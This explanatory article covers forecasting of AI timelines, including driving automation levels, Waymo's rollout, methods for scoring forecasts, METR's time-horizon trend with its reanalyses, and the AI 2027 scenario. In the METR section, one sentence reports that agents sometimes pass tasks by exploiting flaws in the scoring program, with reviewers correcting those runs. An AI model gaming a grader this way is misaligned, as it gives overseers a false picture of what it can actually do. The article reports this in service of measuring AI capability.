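# Forecasting timelines for AI agents, multimodal systems and autonomous driving

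## What a staged forecast claims and how it can be checked

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often staged forecasts, which give a date or range of dates for each of several steps. A company, ministry or research group might name one year for a system's first trials, a later year for its wide use, and perhaps another for when nearly everyone has it. Governments plan policy and investors commit money based on these dates, so it matters whether they tend to be right. Checking them is hard, mostly because the people who publish them seldom say exactly what event they mean.

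The schedules cover several kinds of system. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a computer. An agent told to book a train journey opens a browser, compares fares, fills in the passenger's details and buys the ticket. A vertical system serves a single industry or profession. One example is software that marks suspicious shadows on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. A multimodal system handles more than one kind of input or output, so someone can photograph the blinking light on a dishwasher, ask aloud what is wrong and hear a spoken answer. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Given a picture of a hand about to push a glass near the edge of a table, a good world model predicts that the glass will fall. These categories overlap. A driverless taxi is a vertical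 system that takes in several kinds of sensor data, and its developers may well train it with a world model.

### The levels of driving automation

Unlike the other fields, driving has an agreed scale. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving features into six levels by how the human and the system divide the work.

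| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human drives, though a safety system may step in for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system either steers or controls speed; the human does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road throughout | Traffic jam assist |
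| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system does all the driving within set limits; the human takes over on request | A feature for stop-and-go freeway traffic |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system does all the driving within set limits and needs no human to take over | A driverless taxi in a city centre |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives wherever and whenever a typical human driver could | None on sale |

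Levels 2 and 3 can look the same to a passenger, but they differ in whether the driver must supervise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. The car keeps its lane and its distance on a clogged freeway, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take control at any time. A Level 3 feature might drive the same way on the same freeway, but the driver need not supervise it until it prompts them to take over. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can offer several levels.

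The "set limits" in the table are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is designed to work. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Only Level 5 has no such limits, though even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm.

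"Level 4 by 2027" is a weaker statement than it appears, because the level specifies who is responsible for driving but not where. A shuttle that follows a fixed route round a university campus is Level 4, and so is a taxi that serves an entire city. An observer also cannot determine the level by watching the vehicle on the road, because it depends on the role that the manufacturer designed the system to play. If a forecast names a level without a domain, the manufacturer has considerable room to decide whether it came true.

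### One date, three possible events

At least three dates for the arrival of driverless cars are defensible, depending on whether arrival means a capability shown once, a product on sale or wide coverage. Waymo (2023), the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reports that on 20 October 2015 a legally blind man named Steve Mahan rode through residential streets in Austin, Texas, with no human driver in the car. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) adds that there was no police escort and that the car handled four-way stops, a school bus and unprotected left turns. A product went on sale five years later, when Waymo (2020) opened its driverless service to members of the public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020. Wide coverage took longer. In September 2026, almost eleven years after Mahan's ride, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3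 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the public service at 14 cities, which is still far from nationwide coverage.

Each of these events could be dated differently, depending on what counts. Mahan had already ridden in one of the project's cars in 2012, with a test driver and a police escort, and again in 2014 in a closed parking lot. A generous judge might have accepted either ride as the demonstration. In 2020, before the Phoenix opening, between 5% and 10% of Waymo's rides had no driver, but the passengers were a select group who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Waymo opened San Diego and Tampa in two steps. Compton reported on 2 September 2026 that Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up in those cities, whereas Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives 14 October as the first day anyone could download the app and hail a car.

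Coverage is the hardest to define, because it depends on what one counts. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) measures it by area and describes that expansion as taking place within about a week in October. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts trips, using state regulator data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half the miles Waymo drove there carried no passenger, so counting miles would overstate how much passengers use the service. One could also count the population within reach, the size of the fleet or the driverless share of new cars sold. These measures do not convert into one another, so driverless taxis can operate in fourteen cities while almost nobody owns a driverless car.

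A similar distinction appears in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then comes into use in common products, and then has measurable effects on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps between stages vary greatly in length. American factories began to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they started adopting it, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The eleven years of the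 driverless car are only one case, so they can't be treated as a constant that also applies to software.

### Where the dates come from

Forecasters rest their dates on four main grounds, often on more than one at a time.

The simplest method is to extend a trend. If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, the wait until it reaches a target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ present value). A 32-fold rise takes five doublings, so it takes five years if each doubling takes a year, and three years and nine months if each takes nine months. Setting the target too low by a factor of two makes the forecast only one doubling time too early, while an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. The best-known forecast of this type extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI agents complete.

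Anyone who extends a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue, and that the measured quantity stands for the thing people care about. It is harder to notice when the second assumption fails. Sarma and colleagues recount that scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, and that the leading models then clustered near the top. At that point the test could no longer measure much further improvement. Scores can also rise faster than ability if developers tune their systems to a popular benchmark or if the questions leak into the training data.

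Asking experts avoids the need for a clean data series, but it assumes that people who know a field can also predict when events in it will happen. There is little support for that assumption in the case of AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions differ, but a 69-year gap is surprising. Prediction platforms, which pool many people's forecasts and score their accuracy, have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions. It is not known whether that skill carries over to events decades away.

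In a causal model, the forecaster breaks the event into its supposed ingredients and estimates when each will arrive. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020), the most influential example, starts from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs and works out when developers could afford a comparable amount for an AI system. Its median date was about 2050. Later analysts used newer figures in similar models and got about 2030. Modellers assume that the list of ingredients is complete (here, that enough computation will produce the ability) and that the inputs can be estimated, though in this case they range over several orders of magnitude. The advantage of this method is that critics can identify exactly which number they dispute.

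Some forecasts are announced targets, where a chief executive or a government names a year and sets out to meet it, as Tesla and Waymo have done with driverless fleets. Announcing a date can help make it come true. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, became the basis for the semiconductor trade association's roadmaps, and Gordon Moore remarked that firms knew they would fall behind if they left the curve. But this works only where progress is held back by a lack of effort and money, and where the people who announce the date control the obstacles. A car maker does not control the regulator or the weather. It may also gain from announcing an early date, through its share price or recruiting, whether or not it meets that date, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the estimate is sincere.

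### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be tested only if it has a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether the forecast came true. "Driverless taxis will be common by the end of 2026" has no such rule. A testable version would be "On 31 December 2026, any adult can hail a taxi with no human on board in at least ten US cities, according to the operators' own announcements", which also resolves the San Diego problem. However, Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction platforms must narrow "AGI" to something a judge can verify, and that because narrower targets are easier to hit, the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

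The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

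Squaring the error means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to certainty gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse, and any other departure from the true belief also worsens the expected score. Most published dates for AI carry no probability. One can treat them as claims of certainty, in which case each miss scores 1, but that is harsh on an author who meant "probably".

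When forecasters give ranges, one can count how many outcomes fall inside them. About eight in ten outcomes should fall within 80% ranges. The count is imprecise for small samples, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time if the outcomes are independent. Very wide ranges also score well, even though they are useless as forecasts. A count made before all the events have occurred is biased. In December 2026, for example, a range of 2027 to 2035 is already a miss if the event took place in 2025, but it cannot yet be a hit.

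No forecast of AGI's arrival has resolved, so there are no outcomes to count. A backtest is a partial substitute. The tester fits the method to data up to, say, 2022 and compares its output with what happened afterwards. But the tester already knows what happened, and can try several methods and report only the one that worked. Even a good result covers only the conditions of those years, so it is weak evidence that the method would still work if the trend broke.

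If a forecaster has named a date more than once, the forecasts can also be tested before the outcome is known. The slip rate is the number of years the predicted date moves back per calendar year. If a company says in 2020 that its product will arrive in 2024, and in 2022 that it will arrive in 2025, the date has slipped one year in two, a rate of 0.5. If that rate continues, the three years remaining in 2022 become 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6, and the product arrives in 2028. At a rate of 1, the formula divides by zero because the event never gets closer. Some older predictions of AGI followed roughly this pattern, putting it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made, though the evidence comes from a small dataset.

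Slip can also be negative. The survey of AI researchers gave a date of 2060 in its 2022 edition and 2047 in its 2023 edition, a rate of −13, which is hard to explain by one year's progress alone. A date that moves quickly in either direction is a sign that the forecasters' method or mood is unstable. The comparison is fair only if the event stayed the same. A company that quietly changes "no driver" to "no driver on some roads" can keep its date even though its original forecast has slipped.

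### Why stages need joint reasoning

Suppose driverless taxis will be common in some city by 2030 if three conditions hold: the cars drive well enough, the regulator allows them, and a ride costs no more than passengers will pay. If each condition has an 80% chance and the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%. Most people would guess about 80%, or maybe a bit less.

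The three conditions are probably not independent, and how they are related matters as much as their individual chances. Each fails in 20% of cases, so the chance that all three hold is 80% if the failures always coincide and 40% if they never do. In general, the joint probability of three conditions with chances a, b and c lies between a + b + c − 2 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smallest of the three. A serious crash that both alarms the regulator and raises insurance costs makes failures coincide, which moves the joint probability towards 80%. A trade-off between conditions moves it towards 40%, as when cheap sensors lower the fare but make the cars worse at driving.

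When stages come in sequence, each one implies the one before it, so the probability of near-universal use is the chance of a pilot, times the chance of wide use given a pilot, times the chance of near-universal use given wide use. If a forecaster writes "80%" beside all three stages by 2030, the figures could be these conditional chances, which would put near-universal use at 51%. They could also be overall chances, in which case the forecaster has implied, presumably without noticing, that if the pilot happens by 2030, the other two stages are certain to follow by then.

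Dates compound in a similar way. Suppose a forecast has three stages, each with a median of two years after the one before, and delays have a long tail, so a stage may take much longer than two years. If the delays are independent and exponentially distributed, the median for the whole sequence is about 7.7 years, rather than the six years you get by adding the medians. A schedule can therefore run late even if no single estimate in it is mistaken, and an overrun at the first stage delays all the others unless later stages go faster than planned. A forecaster who gets three stages of one schedule right also deserves less credit than one who gets three unrelated forecasts right, because a single good year for funding may have brought about all three stages.

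## The trend in the length of tasks that AI agents complete

The best-known trend in forecasts about AI agents comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without help. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to METR, the time horizons of leading models have grown exponentially since 2019. Anyone who expects this growth to continue can extrapolate it to estimate when agents will complete tasks that take a person a day or a month.

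Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmarks are hard to compare over time. As they explain in a later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), test designers often pick problems that current models fail, which biases the comparison with people, and models then reach top scores on successive tests more and more quickly. A test hard enough for a 2025 model can't measure the ability of GPT-2, which came out in 2019, but human working time can serve as a scale for both.

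### How METR measures a time horizon

The version of the suite that METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A typical task in between is to write a function or train a program to sort examples into categories. Another program scores the result as a pass or fail.

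METR measures the length of each task by paying people to do it against the clock. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For the 29% of tasks without valid times, for example because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. The people get the same instructions as the agents and no other background. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and somebody who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

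METR then connects each model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it on every task, usually six to eight times. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so reviewers check suspicious runs and correct the scores. The time an agent takes does not affect its horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

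The next step is to fit a logistic curve for each model:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human and p is the model's chance of success. METR chooses a and b for each model to match its passes and failures as closely as possible. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. Setting it to zero gives log₂(t) = a ÷ b, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power a ÷ b. For example, with t in minutes, a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. On a 32-minute task the log-odds are 4.2 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.2, which is a 77% chance of success, and on a 512-minute task they are −1.2, or 23%.

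METR groups close variants of a task into a family and weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The 50% success rate is an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it passed about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

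Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the leading models. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates each horizon without using the release date, so the method does not build in this pattern.

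### From seven months to a warning

In March 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, up from about two seconds for GPT-2. That is a 1,500-fold rise, or ten and a half doublings in six years, which is how METR arrived at its original figure of one doubling every seven months.

Growth in task length looked faster as 2025 went on. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Even so, GPT-5 fell well short of the eight-hour horizon that he had seen reasonable arguments to expect by August 2025.

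METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the estimates for more recent periods fell.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
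| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row still uses METR's old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the other rows, the trend line became steeper because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who relied on the trend since 2023 would therefore have cut every waiting time by a fifth that January, although no model had changed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), an economic study of coding agents, later reported a doubling time of 129 days for the same period, based on METR's public data.

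The larger suite still had few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. When a model passes most of the tasks in a suite, the results give little evidence of the task length at which it would start to fail half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It added no more models until November.

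### How far the numbers depend on the analysis

Two months earlier, METR had found a mistake in its own software, which penalised steep curves. The penalty made every fitted curve slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. In a research note published in March 2026, METR describes the correction and tests other choices that an analyst could reasonably have made.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
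|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Using other plausible curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Down by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to about 7; usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10–15% for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps down by 30% for the strongest models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

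Almost every change makes the strongest models look weaker. For noisy task lengths, this is because of a selection effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest rank there partly because someone overestimated their length, so a model that passes them gets credit for longer work than it has done.

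Failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

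The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these effects, often a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers it the main source of error.

A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), concentrated on the human times. METR treats each task length as exactly known and ignores people's failed attempts. But a task that one person finishes in four hours while three others give up is presumably harder than one that all four finish in four hours. The reanalysis found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, the opposite direction from the reductions in the table. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

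The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in METR's recorded task lengths, because a constant factor cancels out. If every task takes c times as long as METR recorded, every horizon is also c times as long. On the logarithmic chart, this adds log(c) to each point, which shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The slope changes only if c varies with the length of the task.

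ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, an error of this kind that the public data cannot rule out. The recorded times would then understate how long a typical professional needs, and the gap would be larger for longer tasks. Correcting for this would make the trend steeper. For instance, if true lengths were proportional to recorded lengths raised to the power of 1.1, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 3.3 months.

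Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption in METR's equation that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They replace log₂(t) with f(log₂(t)), where f is a flexible curve that can only rise and that all the models share, and fit its shape to data on 228 tasks and 26 models. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for a model than one that takes two minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is then much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and therefore equal steps on the chart. Their models also predicted success on held-out data better than the version of METR's model they used as a baseline, as measured by scores in the same family as the Brier score.

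This makes the doubling times since 2023 harder to interpret, because leading models crossed the flat stretch in those years. GPT-4 was at the start of it, at about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the end by February 2025. Some of the apparent speed could have come from these easier doublings. Using only horizons above 30 minutes gives a rough check. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the newer tasks to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead taken as the seven hours measured on private tasks alone, the doubling time is 4.2 months. Two noisy points are weak evidence for a trend, but they give no sign that the fast growth was confined to the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

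Whether ability has grown exponentially is in doubt. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does, so whether progress looks exponential depends on what is plotted on the vertical axis. The flat stretch is an example. The chart is evidence that models can complete software tasks that take humans increasingly long, but not that models have become twice as able every few months. Any single horizon on it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

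### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its chart on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on a suite with much longer tasks and found a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is tenfold growth a year, with an interval from about fivefold to about fiftyfold. The doubling time in the original chart was seven months, but some news reports gave it as four, which would make the new figure look like a continuation at nearly the same speed.

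Time Horizon 1.1 is the better comparison. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the 131 days that METR had found for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024. The update therefore gives little reason to think that growth has sped up or slowed since January. It does add evidence that the old tasks did not produce the trend, since the trend continued after METR raised the ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

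Kinniment and colleagues also found weaker results on tasks that are costly to carry out and on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

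A likely reason for the gap is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. The method is much harder to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. A program could check nearly all of METR's older tasks, and METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data on real research tasks also imply far shorter horizons than the extrapolated trend.

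The trend does not show when agents will be able to do a researcher's whole job. It would if judgment improved at the same rate from a lower starting point, and METR has seen similar exponential growth in several other fields, with horizons at very different levels. But nobody can yet extrapolate progress on tasks like designing a useful test, because agents score zero on them and a doubling time can't be calculated from zero.

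### When the trend reaches 200 hours

Kinniment and colleagues calculate that if the trend in task length continues, it will reach 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, in July 2027. They present this as a naive extrapolation. Working through it shows how much each uncertain number affects the result.

The period from 20 November 2026 to mid-July 2027 is about 7.8 months, or 2.2 doublings at 3.6 months each. Dividing 200 hours by 2^2.2 gives a starting level of roughly 45 hours, which agrees with the report of a working week.

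| Assumption | Wait from 20 November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.1 months | 4.5 months | April 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 7.7 months | July 2027 |
| Doubling every 4.9 months | 10.5 months | October 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months, as in the original trend | 15 months | February 2028 |

The first three rows treat the 45 hours as exact. If that level were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible for the older data, the wait would change by log₂(2.3) = 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months. The date would be March 2027 if 45 hours is an underestimate and November 2027 if it is an overestimate. This error moves the date more than using either end of METR's interval for the doubling time does, because the target is only two doublings away. For a target ten doublings away, the doubling time would matter more.

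Combining the two errors widens the range further. Fast growth from a true level above 100 hours would reach 200 hours in January 2027, while slow growth from about 20 hours would take until April 2028. Neither extreme is likely, because both errors would have to be large and shift the date in the same direction.

Growth in task length could slow down. Developers have been devoting a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which may explain much of the faster growth since 2024, but that share cannot rise indefinitely. Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. Newsroom America mentions an earlier METR study from the same month, which found that AI might be roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's interval comes from fitting a line to past models, so it cannot account for either possibility.

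### How earlier forecasts from the trend turned out

A forecaster in early 2025 who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour and assumed one doubling every seven months would have predicted a horizon of 60 × 2^(12/7) = 197 minutes, or 3.3 hours, for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the forecast.

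A forecast based on the recent pace would have come closer. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Greenblatt's recent doubling time of 135 days would raise that to 5.8 hours six months later, just inside the interval, while his long-run doubling time of 210 days would raise it to only 4.2 hours, which is outside. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 reached about seven hours, not far from 5.8. However, this backtest favors fast growth because it ends on a model that was unusually far ahead of its predecessor.

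On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose Biological Anchors model dates from 2020, predicted that the leading 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of around five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She went a little higher than the trend because she could not tell whether the recent speed-up was real.

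On 5 March Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor, with more than twice the horizon. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its interval was wide, and put more weight on the individual tasks. The data included 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and converted a large computer game to run on another system, both imperfectly. These projects would take one person weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of it. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

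Neither of her forecasts looks quite right in December. If the horizon was about 45 hours on 20 November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 58 hours on 31 December. That is above the 80th percentile of the forecast she withdrew and well below the one that replaced it. But if the estimate is off by a factor of 2.3, the true figure could be anywhere from 25 to 133 hours. Her first median is just below that range, and her second guess is well inside it. The new suite also differs from the one she had in mind. She was probably right to raise her forecast, but the measurements are too coarse to show much more.

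Her first forecast was low because, like the seven-month backtest, it relied on the long-run average. METR published Time Horizon 1.1 two weeks later. Applied to a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025, its doubling time since 2023 would have given about 42 hours at the end of 2026, and its doubling time since 2024 about 115 hours. The second figure is nearly three times the first only because its trend line starts a year later.

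Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for tasks this long. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before, but a team can usually split a month-long project into parts and may do better for having written down how the parts fit together. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and by the same logic many projects that take months may only be collections of tasks that take weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others, and reaching a 200-hour horizon would matter little. Cotra thinks this will probably not work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. One of her colleagues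 has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need, which would leave out whatever people can do in parallel.

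## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how AI agents might take over programming, and then AI research itself, during 2027. It came out two weeks after METR published its trend in task length, which the small group of forecasters used as a main input. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates four times, first later and then earlier, explaining why each time.

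The title *AI 2027* refers to the year the authors considered the single most likely, but their medians were later because the arrival could be late by much more than it could be early. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion essay, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI until 2024, had a median of 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still.

### The stages of the scenario

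The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that stays slightly ahead of its competitors.

| Date in the scenario | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents sold as personal assistants can order a burrito or add up a budget, but they are unreliable and few people use them. Specialised coding agents begin to change programmers' work |
| Early 2026 | Coding agents noticeably speed up OpenBrain's own research |
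| March 2027 | A "superhuman coder" takes over the company's programming |
| September 2027 | A "superhuman AI researcher" outperforms the company's scientists |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task |

The story splits into two endings after October 2027, before superintelligence arrives. In one, the race continues, and in the other, the company slows down.

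AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that gets as much programming done as a leading AI company would if it had 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. In the scenario, the last three stages follow within ten months because each new AI speeds up work on the next.

### How the model arrives at a date

The simpler of the two models for the coder extends METR's trend. Its inputs are a starting time horizon, a doubling time, the horizon at which an agent could replace programmers, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It uses the 80% horizon, which is considerably shorter than the 50% horizon.

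The doubling time may shrink as the horizon grows. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

months. This total never exceeds D ÷ (1 − r), however large n is. With D = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the horizon therefore passes every finite length within 45 months. The table below uses these values as an illustration, with 2,000 working hours to the year.

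| Starting horizon and target | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to one working month | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes to ten working years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.9 seconds to ten working years | 9.8 years | 3.5 years |

In the last row, the agent starts with a horizon a thousand times shorter than in the row above. This delays it by almost four years if the doubling time is fixed, but by only about five months if the doubling time shrinks. The pseudonymous writer titotal raised this objection in a long critique in June 2025, arguing that the early date came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve and very little from the data. titotal also noticed that a graph the AI 2027 team had circulated did not match their model.

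Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, acknowledge the error in the graph. But the AI Futures Project still assumes faster-than-exponential growth, which it defends in *AI Futures Model* (2025), a description of the model that replaced the first one. Some future AI will presumably outperform people on tasks of every length, so its horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a decent argument that the curve bends upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

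With median inputs, the first model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if growth was faster than exponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The newer model is at least as sensitive to assumptions about the shape of growth. Thomas Kwa of METR, a lead author of the time-horizon study, has pointed out that a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, can move the date of automated coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it. Under Kokotajlo's settings, switching to an exponential curve moved the date from 2029 to 2034. An exponential curve with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030, so if the recent pace of growth continues, an early date doesn't depend on the disputed assumption that growth is faster than exponential.

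### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

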